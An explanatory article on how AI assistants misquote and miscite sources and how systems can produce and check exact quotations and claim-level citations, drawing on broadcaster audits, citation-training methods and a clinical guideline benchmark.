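Three in 1,383 is about 0.2%, far below Zhang and colleagues' 30%, but the two studies measured different things. Worledge and colleagues measured citation precision, so an answer could pass even if it quoted a "That's why" that made no sense out of context. The workers also saw each quotation inside a short snippet, so they could easily have missed a passage several pages later that withdrew the claim.

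### Exact quotations, unfair selection

An answer can mislead even when every quotation is exact and in context, if the quotations as a group don't represent the source. Suppose the hospital report gives results for 20 wards, and medication errors fell on five of them and stayed the same on the other 15. An AI describes only four of the five successful wards and quotes the report's result for each. Each quotation is exact, in context and supports what the AI wrote about that ward. Citation precision and citation coverage are both 100%, but a reader would wrongly conclude that naps usually work.

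Zhang and colleagues include this problem under "other misleading information" and compare it to media bias, which can arise purely from what an outlet chooses to report. Automatic measures detected this type worst. Even a measure designed for it, which compares the emotional tone of the summary with that of the article, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the annotators' labels. Comparing tone wouldn't help much with the wards either, because "errors did not change" is barely more negative in tone than "errors fell".

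How much a checker has to read depends on the fault. The checker usually needs only the previous sentence for a stray "but" or "that", but needs the rest of the page for the exam question. To notice selective quotation, the checker has to read the passages that the AI left out.

That takes little work with the 20 wards, because only one of the 16 omitted results is favourable and reading any two of them would reveal the problem. Random checks work much worse when the AI omits a single decisive sentence. If only one of 200 unquoted sentences mentions that the hospitals' error records were unreliable, a checker who reads 20 of them at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Searching for words such as "however", "limitation" or "no difference" would be a better use of the time, and someone with a reason to dispute the answer might do that without being asked.

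The unfair selection may come from the retriever rather than the model. If the retriever supplied only passages about successful wards, the model could quote every relevant passage it received and still misrepresent the report. A checker who sees only those passages would find nothing wrong, so the check has to include the full document, or at least a second search for contrary results.

Quoting more doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because quoting all 20 results would overwhelm the reader. "Errors fell on five of the 20 wards" is short and fair, but if the report never gives that total, the AI has to write the sentence itself. The checker then has to count the wards. This takes longer than matching a quotation, but it checks how many wards had fewer errors, which the four exact quotations concealed.

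## How a system produces and checks an exact quotation

The misleading quotations described so far were copied correctly, but AI assistants also put incorrect wording in quotation marks. This is worse than a loose paraphrase, because a reader who sees quotation marks has little reason to check the wording against the source.

### How often assistants alter quotations

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest tests, run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in May and June 2025. Of the 2,709 responses to a shared set of questions, 1,053 contained a direct quotation. The journalists checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the response named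 the right speaker. They found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of these 1,053 responses. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot, which quoted least, to 20% for Gemini, and was about 11% for ChatGPT and Perplexity together, calculated from the totals.

In one of the examples, the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham, England, had gone on strike. The answer included a list of "Key Quotes", one of which was attributed to Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the union Unite. The BBC article that Perplexity cited did quote Graham, but in different words.

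| Graham's words in the BBC article | Perplexity's version |
|---|---|
| "our members can't afford to have" | "Our members cannot withstand" |
| "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000" | "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000" |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" |

This is false as a quotation, and it loses the anger of "savage". Most of it would be acceptable as a paraphrase, although compensation is only one kind of mitigation. The same answer contained two other quotations, from the union and the city council, that the evaluators couldn't find in the cited articles or anywhere else.

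The 12% is a share of responses, so it doesn't measure how many quotations were wrong. The BBC's first round of research, published in February 2025, found that 13% of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. Because the two rounds counted different things, the similar percentages don't show whether assistants improved.

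The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No new round seems to have appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results. Current rates may well be lower, because the models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. The problem extends beyond news, since lawyers have also filed AI-fabricated quotations in court.

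### Why a model can miscopy

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far, including any source passage in the prompt. It then picks a token, usually one of the most probable. An opening quotation mark makes the source's next word more probable, but the model can still pick a different one.

Small error rates add up over a long quotation. If the model copies each token correctly with a probability of 99.9%, its chance of copying 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. In reality the risk varies between tokens and is probably highest where the source's wording is unusual and a more common phrase would fit.

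One of Gemini's errors in the EBU study was to misquote a speaker on a satirical French radio programme. The speaker had said "c'était pas", a casual way of saying "it wasn't". Gemini changed this to "ce n'est pas", which is more formal and in the present tense, and added "non, non" at the end. Misquotations can also come from other reports of the same event. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". His words were "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the Canadian evaluator thought this probably caused the mistake.

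A model's ability to copy text exactly can depend on details unrelated to the content, such as the format of the prompt. Jo (2026), in *The Brain That Goes Quiet*, asked a model with about one billion parameters to repeat a stored answer. The model repeated it exactly in all nine attempts when the answer followed a plain marker, but in none of nine when the same answer was in quotation marks. In a longer, repetitive text, it changed "VRAM slack" (spare memory on a graphics card) to "RAM slack", which refers to a different kind of memory. This was a small test of a very small model, so the rates are weak evidence about the assistants people normally use.

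### Letting software copy the words

The most reliable solution is for the model to choose a passage and for ordinary software to copy it. Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, describes a version developed for healthcare at the engineering company Invetech:

1. Software splits the documents into chunks of about a paragraph and gives each one a unique reference, such as a title and section number.
2. The model receives the relevant chunks with their references.
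3. It writes an answer and adds the reference to everything it quotes.
4. The software deletes the model's version of each quotation, looks up the reference and inserts the stored text.
5. If the reference doesn't exist, the software treats the quotation as invalid.

The reader sees the inserted text in a blue box and the model's own words outside it. The software copies the boxed text directly from the stored text, so the model cannot change its wording. But the model can still choose an irrelevant chunk or give the reference of the wrong one, and the software will copy that chunk. Copying also does nothing to prevent errors in the text outside the box.

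In a test with 60 questions, Yeung found no altered text in the boxes. Outside the boxes, 2% of answers contained unsupported statements, compared with 12% for an ordinary system. The difference is about six answers on a private dataset, so it is only weak evidence that the method also improves the model's own prose. This basic version can also display only whole chunks, so a reader who needs one sentence gets a paragraph.

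Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers a similar feature that works with sentences. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software first divides plain text and PDF documents into sentences. The model marks its citations in a standard format, and the software converts them into the cited text and its location. The location is a range of characters for plain text but only a range of pages for a PDF, so someone checking a PDF may have to search those pages for the cited text. The feature can't cite scanned pages that have no extractable text.

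The programmer Simon Willison connects the feature to Yeung's method and writes that it handles the difficult parts for developers. Unlike Yeung's method, it gives the reader an answer in Claude's own words, with the cited text supplied as separate data. A developer can display the two side by side, but the sentence beside an exact citation can still be inaccurate. The documentation also doesn't describe any lookup for words that Claude puts in quotation marks within the answer.

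In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic said that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". A valid pointer means only that the cited passage exists. The current version omits that wording, though it describes the same mechanism. In it, Anthropic also warns developers who extract several facts at once to check that each has a citation, because the feature doesn't guarantee one.

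Anthropic (2025) quotes a customer, the financial software company Endex, as saying that the feature reduced invented sources and formatting problems from 10% to 0%. The announcement doesn't explain how Endex measured this, and the figure combines two different faults.

### Restricting the model's next word

A second approach lets the model write the quotation but blocks every token that would depart from the source. This is a form of constrained decoding. While the model is inside quotation marks, software keeps track of every place in the source where the quotation so far occurs. It then allows only the tokens that come next in one of those places, or the closing quotation mark. If *P*(*t*) is the model's original probability for token *t*, the new probability of an allowed token is

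*P*′(*t*) = *P*(*t*) ÷ (sum of *P* over all allowed tokens)

and the probability of every other token is zero.

Suppose the model has copied Graham's words as far as "can't afford to have" and gives "drastic" a probability of 70% and "savage" 5%. If the article continues with "savage" and the software doesn't let the quotation end there, the software rules out "drastic" and raises the probability of "savage" to 100%. GopherCite, a 2022 system from the AI company DeepMind, constrained its output in this way to make its quotations exact.

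The result is always a continuous piece of the source. Unlike a lookup of whole chunks, it can be as short as a phrase, which suits a concise answer. However, the model chooses the first few words before it is clear what follows them in the source. If it begins with "our members" and those words occur only in a sentence about a meeting on Tuesday, it has to continue with that sentence or stop. It can also stop too early, because the constraint allows a quotation to end just before a qualification such as "but only in the first week".

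The method requires control over how the model picks each token, which commercial services often don't give their users. The software also has to detect when a quotation begins, so the constraint doesn't apply if the model never opens a quotation mark.

### Training a model to quote

Training can make a model copy more often, even from memory. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, developed a method called Quote-Tuning, which encourages a model to reproduce text from Wikipedia that it probably saw in training. They measured copying with the QUIP score, the share of all 25-character strings in a response that also occur in the trusted text:

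QUIP = (25-character strings found in Wikipedia) ÷ (all 25-character strings in the response)

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on questions from Google searches. For each question, the model wrote several responses. The researchers picked two of similar length, one with a clearly higher score than the other, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one, which required no labeling by hand. They tested the model on more Google search questions and on questions from the discussion site Reddit.

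| QUIP score | Google questions | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.9% | 26.8% |
| Instructed to use only what can be attributed to Wikipedia | 36.2% | 28.0% |
| Highest-scoring of 32 responses | 50.4% | 37.6% |
| After Quote-Tuning | 54.5% | 41.4% |

The instruction alone barely changed the score, while training raised it by more than half. The trained model's answers were also slightly closer to the reference answers on the Google questions. But the original model scored 34.9% without being trained to quote, so many of the matches are probably common phrases.

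A false sentence can also score high. The reference answer to one question is "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar won the award a record six times". If a model instead wrote "LeBron James won the award a record six times", the name would be wrong, but nine of the sentence's 21 strings of 25 characters would lie entirely within the copied ending. The sentence would therefore score at least 43%, well above the original model's average.

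Quote-Tuning therefore makes copying more likely but doesn't guarantee any particular quotation. The copied text also has no quotation marks or source, so the reader needs software to find it. The training might still help a model that rarely quotes, when used alongside one of the stricter methods.

### Searching for the quotation afterwards

The simplest method is to let the model write freely and then search the source for each quotation. This works with any model, including one that somebody else runs. If a quotation isn't in the source, the system can ask the model to try again, or remove the quotation marks and check the sentence as a paraphrase. Replacing the quotation with the closest passage in the source is riskier, because the rest of the answer may depend on the model's wording.

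A plain search would reject a genuine quotation if the source used curly apostrophes and the quotation used straight ones. It would also accept "effective in reducing medication errors" as a quotation from a source that says "ineffective in reducing medication errors". The following procedure handles the most common problems, and its word limits are only suggestions.

```
NORMALISE(text)
    make curly quotation marks and apostrophes straight
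    turn long dashes into hyphens
    rejoin words split by a hyphen at the end of a line
    turn each run of spaces and line breaks into one space
    change "[T]he" to "The"
    put everything in lower case
    keep all digits, decimal points, minus signs and % signs

CHECK(quote, source)
    Q = NORMALISE(quote), without a final comma or full stop
    S = NORMALISE(source), with a record of each word's position
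    split Q into pieces at every ellipsis and bracketed insertion

    if Q has fewer than 5 words,
    or a piece next to an ellipsis has fewer than 3:
        return "too short to tell"

    matches = every place in S where the first piece
              occurs as whole words
    for each later piece:
        limit = 5 words after a bracket, 50 after an ellipsis
        extend each match to the next piece, within the limit
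        discard the matches that can't be extended

    if no matches remain:  return "not found"
    if several remain:     return "found more than once",
                           with every position
    return "found", with the position, the words left out
                    and the words inserted
```

Normalisation is meant to remove differences that don't affect meaning, but it can easily remove ones that do. A program that deletes all punctuation will treat "1.5%" and "15%" as the same number. A program that rejoins words split across lines will turn "night-shift" into "nightshift" if the line breaks after the hyphen. It should search again with the hyphen restored before rejecting the quotation.

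Ellipses and brackets need the most care because they let the writer change the text. Suppose the hospital report had said that "a nap before the shift did not cut medication errors". An AI could quote this as "a nap before the shift … cut medication errors". Both pieces are genuine, in the right order and close together, so the procedure finds a match. The procedure therefore also returns the omitted words. A program can flag omissions that contain "not", "may" or a number, and a person can read the rest.

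The minimum length prevents matches on words that could appear in many sources. A two-word quotation may still be accurate, so the procedure returns "too short to tell" and a person checks it. Repeated passages matter because their contexts can differ. A report might state a hypothesis in its introduction and repeat the same sentence in its conclusion, after testing it. A search that stops at the first match would send the reader to the introduction even if the quotation came from the conclusion.

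One clinical study reports verbatim compliance, the share of an AI's quotations that pass such a search. A different rule for punctuation or ellipses could change this figure, so it means little without the matching rule.

### Why a similarity score misleads

Some programs accept a quotation if it is similar enough to the source. A common measure is the ratio computed by SequenceMatcher, a tool included with the programming language Python:

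ratio = 2*M* ÷ *T*

*M* is the number of characters the tool matches between the two texts, and *T* is the total number of characters in both. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

The table applies this to the invented line "A nap before the shift may cut medication errors by 15% among night nurses in Norwegian hospitals", which has 97 characters without its full stop.

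| Quotation | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The line itself | 1.00 |
| Exact | A 1,000-character passage that contains the line | 0.18 at most |
| Exact | A copy of the line with two words hyphenated across line breaks | 0.98 |
| "may not cut" instead of "may cut" | The line itself | 0.98 |
| "may" left out | The line itself | 0.98 |
| "75%" instead of "15%" | The line itself | 0.99 |

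The exact quotation scores only 0.18 against the long passage because most of the passage's 1,000 characters have no match in the quotation. Even if the tool matches all 97 characters of the quotation, the ratio is 2 × 97 ÷ (97 + 1,000). A false quotation scores five times as high when compared with the right line.

Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026), in *Models for minimalist RAG*, used this ratio to judge the quotations produced by B1ade, a small model they had trained to answer from passages. Their printed code compares each quotation with each whole passage and keeps the highest ratio. It labels a quotation "exact" at 0.8 or above, "partial" from 0.5 and "inaccurate" below that. Even a perfectly copied quotation reaches 0.8 only if it is at least two-thirds as long as the passage, and 0.5 only if it is at least a third as long.

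The paper reports that 494 of B1ade's 1,274 quotations (38.8%) were accurate. It doesn't print the function that normalises the texts, but standardising spaces and capitals wouldn't correct for the difference in length between a quotation and its passage. Unless the passages were very short, the method probably rejected many correct quotations, and it may also have accepted some with a changed word. This also weakens the comparison between models. Qwen, another small model, scored 49.2%, but it may have scored higher than B1ade only because it quoted more of each passage.

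Comparing the quotation with the most similar stretch of the same length solves the length problem, but no threshold can separate harmless small changes from those that alter the meaning. The two hyphenated words together add four characters, as does "not" with its space, so both changes give a ratio of exactly 0.98. In a 500-character quotation, adding "not" would lower the ratio only to 0.996. Similarity is better used to locate the passage the model probably meant. The program can then list the differences word by word, so that a person can spot an added "not".

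### What a match leaves open

A quotation can match its source word for word and still be attributed to the wrong speaker. ChatGPT attributed the description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, when the cited article attributed it to the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. The words were correct, so a search would have found them. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) gives a subtler case, in which Perplexity attributed a statement to a "commentator" without mentioning that the commentator was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. An article usually names the speaker close to the quotation, so showing the surrounding sentences lets the reader check the name without opening the source.

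The document may also be the wrong edition. Yeung warns that a collection can contain several revisions of one document, and a quotation from a withdrawn medical guideline still matches that guideline exactly. In a related case from the EBU's toolkit, Copilot wrongly said that Sweden had not yet joined NATO, accurately citing a 2023 article written before Sweden joined in 2024. A system can reduce this risk by storing each document's date and version and showing them beside the quotation.

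Software can only compare a quotation with the text it has, which may itself contain errors. If a program converts a scanned report into text and reads "15%" as "16%", a quotation of "16%" will pass every later check. Transcripts and news reports also may not give a speaker's exact words. If ChatGPT had cited an article that put "stupid trade war" in quotation marks, the search would have found the phrase, even though Trudeau said something else. A quotation missing from the cited page may be real but come from another page, so a failed search doesn't prove that the AI invented it.

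Translated quotations rarely have a single correct wording to search for. The EBU's report translates Gemini's French phrase "coucou nazi" as "Nazi hello" on one page and "Nazi salute" on the next, so a search for one would miss the other. An AI that quotes a foreign source can give the original wording, which software can check, and mark the English as its own translation. Someone who reads both languages still has to check the translation as they would a paraphrase.

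Finally, a search for marked quotations misses copied words that have no quotation marks. A journalist at the US broadcaster NPR called it misleading that Perplexity didn't use the marks to separate direct quotations from paraphrases. To find such cases, a program has to compare the whole answer with the source and look for long runs of identical words, much as plagiarism detectors do.

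## Matching each claim to the passage that supports it

An answer made only of quotations is often long and may lack a conclusion, even when software guarantees that the quotations are exact. One compromise is to state each claim in plain words and show the exact supporting passage beside it. The reader gets a short answer and can check it without opening a document. This works only if the passage supports everything in the claim, and current models often provide a passage that doesn't fully support the claim, even when they copy the passage perfectly.

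### A proposal for answers built to be checked

*Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"*, a May 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that people rarely open the small citation links in chatbots' answers. It proposes that an AI find a primary source, answer with an exact quotation that includes enough context to be understood, and name its author. Readers could expand the quotation to see it highlighted in the full document. A fast, cheap model would check that the quotation matches the source, although a plain text search would do this more reliably.

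The post includes the author's instructions to Claude. Each answer starts with a summary of under 100 characters, followed by a quotation, the date and a link. The quotation is usually two to six sentences long, with the most important sentences in bold, and the author prefers one continuous passage to several fragments. Even this format includes a paraphrase, because the summary is in Claude's words, and the quotation has to support it.

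One commenter objected that the approach works only when a source already states the fact explicitly and at the right level for the reader, and that it seemed to offer nothing to someone who wants an explanation, a synthesis or original reasoning. The author agreed that these tasks are "most of what people want LLMs to do" and suggested that the model handle them by retrieving sources, writing its synthesis and then checking the result against the sources. The interface would label inferences and keep the source text at most one click away.

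The reply answers the objection but loses the main advantage of the original proposal, because the reader now has to judge whether the quotations support the synthesis. The author hasn't tested how often they do, but other researchers have.

### Citing before, during or after writing

A system can choose its supporting passages before, while or after it writes. The system built by Slobodkin and colleagues chooses them first. The model copies out relevant spans, and software searches the documents for each one and discards any it can't find. The model then sorts the remaining spans into groups, one for each planned sentence, and writes the sentences one at a time. Each sentence is based on its own group of spans, which also serves as its citation.

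Early answer engines probably added citations as they wrote, though their makers didn't publish the details. In 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Responses that people found more helpful tended to have worse citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that some engines got better citations by copying web pages closely, including parts that didn't help answer the question.

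Worledge and colleagues compared choosing passages first with finding them afterwards. When GPT-4 wrote from quotations it had already picked, between 95% and 100% of citations supported at least one claim in their sentence. In samples from the two systems that found passages afterwards, 34 of 193 Vertex citations and 28 of 244 Gemini citations supported nothing. These systems also had the low citation coverage seen earlier (43.4% and 15.0%, compared with about 85% for the entailed answers). Timing doesn't explain all of this difference. GPT-4 wrote the Vertex answers from memory, so the passages Vertex searched may not have contained support for some of the claims.

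Finding citations after an answer is written is hard partly because a passage can share a sentence's vocabulary without supporting its claim. For example, GPT-4 wrote that people use plain English to make information accessible, and Vertex cited a style guide for technical standards, which recommends clear writing but isn't about plain English. About two-thirds of the faulty Vertex citations and three-quarters of the faulty Gemini ones had this problem.

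The second reason is that a claim may need several passages at once. "Z is X's maternal grandfather" follows from one passage that names Y as X's mother and another that names Z as Y's father, but from neither alone. A system that scores passages one by one will reject both. The computation needed to test every combination grows quickly, since ten passages have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations. Worledge and colleagues suggest splitting the sentence into smaller claims and finding one passage for each.

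*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to adding citations after an answer is written. The researchers compared this with citing while writing on four datasets, mostly using a small Llama 3.1 model. On one set of open-ended questions, the most advanced method for citing afterwards included 75% of the expected citations, compared with 37% for the equivalent method that cites while writing. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to verify, citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but included only 27% of the expected citations, against 74% for citing afterwards. The researchers recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes work and citing while writing for strict claim checking.

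The FEVER figures are hard to reconcile. The correctness score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%. Yet the paper defines recall almost exactly as it defines coverage, which was 27%. The comparison also leaves out Slobodkin and colleagues' method, so it doesn't show that citing afterwards is better than choosing the passages first.

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines the approaches. A model drafts an answer with citations, and a checking program removes the sentences that the cited passages don't support. The model also answers the question separately from each useful passage, and the program checks those answers too. Finally, the model merges the surviving cited statements into one answer. In tests on five models and four datasets, this improved the citations without making the answers less accurate. However,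 the merging step rewords statements after they have been checked, which can introduce new errors.

### How LongCite and SelfCite choose sentences

In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) train a model to cite exact sentences from documents of up to 128,000 tokens. Software first numbers every sentence in the document. After each statement, the model writes the number of a supporting sentence or a range such as 12–14, so the software can look up the text. Fixed-length chunks often cut sentences in half, and citing numbered sentences avoids this.

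To make training examples, the researchers had a language model write a question and answer about a long document. Software used the answer to find relevant 128-token chunks of the document. The language model then linked each statement in the answer to some of those chunks and picked out the sentences in them that supported it. After discarding answers with too few citations, the researchers had 44,600 examples. Although the citations in these examples were added after the answers were written, the model trained on them cites as it writes.

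Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, improve the choice of sentences without any labelled examples. They measure how much the model's own probability of writing a statement depends on the cited text. Let *r* be the statement, *C* the whole document and *E* the cited sentences. The method calculates two quantities:

drop = log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

hold = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*)

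A large drop means that the model needs the cited sentences to write the statement. A hold near zero or above means that they are enough by themselves. The sum of the two is the reward:

reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

Suppose the model gives a statement a probability of 10% with the whole document, 1% without the cited sentences and 8% with only those sentences. (Real probabilities for whole sentences are far smaller, but only the ratios affect the reward.) Using natural logarithms, the drop is 2.30, the hold is −0.22 and the reward is 2.08. Removing an irrelevant citation might leave the probability at 10%, while keeping only that citation might reduce it to 0.5%, for a reward of −3.00. The system generates ten candidate citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. The researchers can also train the model to prefer the winning citations,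 so that it needs fewer attempts later.

The table shows results on the LongCite project's test set. Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. GPT-4o judged whether each citation supports its statement.

| System | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), with instructions only | 19.7 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 65.6 | 220 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, with instructions only | 67.2 | 132 |
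| LongCite (8B) | 72.0 | 85 |
| LongCite, as rerun by Chuang and colleagues | 73.8 | 84 |
| The same model, choosing the best of ten citations | 77.5 | 93 |
| The same model, after SelfCite training and choosing the best of ten | 79.1 | 95 |

The trained models are small, and they beat much larger ones from 2024. Asking a model not trained to cite for citations also made its answers worse. GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it had to cite, while the score of LongCite's Llama model rose from 67.6 to 71.7.

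SelfCite's reward measures what influenced the model, which isn't quite the same as what supports the claim. If the model can state that Berlin is Germany's capital without the source, removing the supporting sentence barely changes the probability that it makes the claim, so good and bad citations get similar rewards. If a report gives the same finding in its summary and its conclusion, removing one copy leaves the other, so citing both earns a higher reward, although the reader needs only one.

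### Spans that are too short or too long

The same reward would favour citing an entire document, because the citation would then contain all the evidence and leave none outside it. Chuang and colleagues therefore reject candidate citations of more than 384 tokens unless they consist of a single sentence. During training, when the losing citation was shorter than the winner, they padded it with random nearby sentences, which kept the model from learning that longer citations are always better.

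GPT-4o's citations, by contrast, averaged about six sentences each. Slobodkin and colleagues measured how much time shorter spans save, and what they can lose.

| | Sentences fully supported | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries citing whole documents | 89.3% | 47 |
| Summaries citing chosen spans | 79.9% | 22 |
| Answers citing whole documents | 87.6% | 59 |
| Answers citing chosen spans | 94.4% | 35 |

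Short spans reduced checking time by 53% for summaries and 41% for answers. But for summaries, they also reduced the share of supported sentences by more than nine percentage points. The spans gave at least partial support to about 42% of the 109 sentences that failed, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the span or in the next one. The model could see the text around the spans and had used some of it.

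This suggests highlighting the short span and displaying the sentences around it. The reader can start with the highlighted words and read the surrounding text only if something is missing. When Slobodkin and colleagues extended partial-sentence spans to whole sentences, their automatic support score also improved.

### Exact quotations beside clinical claims

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed test of this design. It used four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections of the guidelines. In each set of three, one asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one concerned how to discuss a decision with a patient.

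A language model picked the relevant sections for each question, about four on average, and all fourteen models tested received the same sections. They were instructed to answer in two or three short sentences and follow each claim with a short, exact quotation. Each sentence also had to make sense without its quotation.

The researchers then checked whether each claim had a citation, which they call citation coverage. Next, software searched the cited section for the quotation, allowing for ellipses and for differences such as capitals. Finally, a language model judged whether the quotations that passed supported everything in the claim. The judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotations. All percentages in the table are shares of the model's claims.

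| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | Fully supported | Fully supported, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0% | 96.5% | 60.3% | 78.6% |
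| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 46.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 36.3% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached an exact quotation to at least 90% of their claims. Copying is therefore nearly solved for these models, at least when they are given the right sections. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the search, but they fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

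The three weakest models often failed earlier. For example, only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed the search. Part of GPT-4.1 mini's low score came from where it put its citations. It tended to put them all at the end of the answer, but the researchers credited each citation only to the nearest claim before it. When they let a citation count for up to five claims, the share of its claims with a citation rose from 49.6% to 86.3%.

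### What the quotations left out

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised counselling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Its quotation mentioned "the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" for this purpose but not the 12th week. The quotation also began partway through a sentence, leaving out the words that specified which patients the advice was for. A doctor would have to look up both details.

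The judge marked the claim as partly supported because the quotation didn't include the 12 weeks, though the guideline may well include them and the advice may well be correct. A detail missing from the quotation was by far the most common of the four types of failure that Zhang and colleagues defined. The shares below combine their counts for all fourteen models, covering 3,145 claims that had an exact quotation but not full support.

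| Type of failure | What the claim does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Includes a detail that the quotation lacks | 86.6% |
| Strength inflation | Makes a recommendation stronger, such as "must" for "should" | 9.3% |
| Scope inflation | Applies a finding to a wider group of patients | 3.7% |
| Causal upgrade | Presents an association as a cause | 0.4% |

The last three are familiar kinds of paraphrase drift, but together they account for only about one failure in seven. Most often, the model wrote a more detailed sentence than its quotation could support. Complete mismatches were rare. Opus 5's quotations at least partly supported 99.7% of the claims that had them.

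Among claims with exact quotations, 37.8% of Opus 5's were fully supported, compared with 76.9% of GPT-5.4's. Long sentences are harder to support in full, and Opus 5 wrote more of them, but this explains only a small part of the gap. If Opus 5 had written GPT-5.4's mix of short, medium and long sentences, with its own success rate for each, its figure would have risen to about 44.5%. Even for sentences of under 25 words, GPT-5.4 led by 81.0% to 59.3%.

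Full support is also a demanding standard. GLM-5.2 wrote that two statins can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%, but its quotation described "high-intensity" reductions. A heart specialist would probably know that these mean the same thing, but a patient would not.

### Finding the missing evidence

The researchers suspected that most of the missing details were in the sections the models had read. For each partly supported claim with an unsupported addition, they asked a language model to copy out the missing evidence from those sections. Software then confirmed that the copied text was in the source. This recovered evidence for 316 of Opus 5's 345 cases and raised its share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. For GPT-5.4, the share rose from 75.6% to 92.7%.

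These figures may be somewhat too high, because the software confirmed that the recovered text was genuine, but no separate judge confirmed that it supported the claim. Still, the result suggests that finding citations afterwards can work well when the search covers a few sections that the model actually used rather than the whole web. A system could let the model write its answer, check each claim, and then fetch a second quotation only where the first doesn't fully support the claim.

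Better instructions also helped. The original prompt asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". The researchers changed only that request, asking instead for a passage that supports "EVERY point the claim makes". The share of claims with full support rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Across all models, quotations became about 27% longer, which seems acceptable. GPT-4.1 mini got worse overall because it attached fewer citations.

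The improvement is probably smaller than 17 percentage points for Opus 5 and 13 for GPT-5.4. The researchers ran the original prompt three times and used the first run for comparison, which was the worst of the three for both models. Measured against the three-run averages of 41.2% for Opus 5 and 78.4% for GPT-5.4, the gains are closer to 13 and 10 points.

The test was also easier than real use, because the questions came from the guidelines themselves. And it measured support, not medical accuracy.

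### Checking support automatically

Software can check whether a passage supports a claim in two main ways. An entailment model predicts whether the passage implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. An LLM judge makes the same comparison by following written instructions. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, describes both methods as increasingly common for scoring long answers.

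Entailment models are smaller, but they perform worse on long passages and on claims that need several citations. In Slobodkin and colleagues' test on answers, an entailment model classified 49.8% of sentences that cited whole documents as supported, while people classified 87.6% as supported. For sentences that cited short spans, the figures were 89.3% and 94.4%. Some of the larger gap may come from differences in how the two scores treated sentences without citations. Zhang and colleagues, who made LongCite, replaced the entailment model with GPT-4o partly because it was better at recognising partial support, and its judgements agreed more closely with people's.

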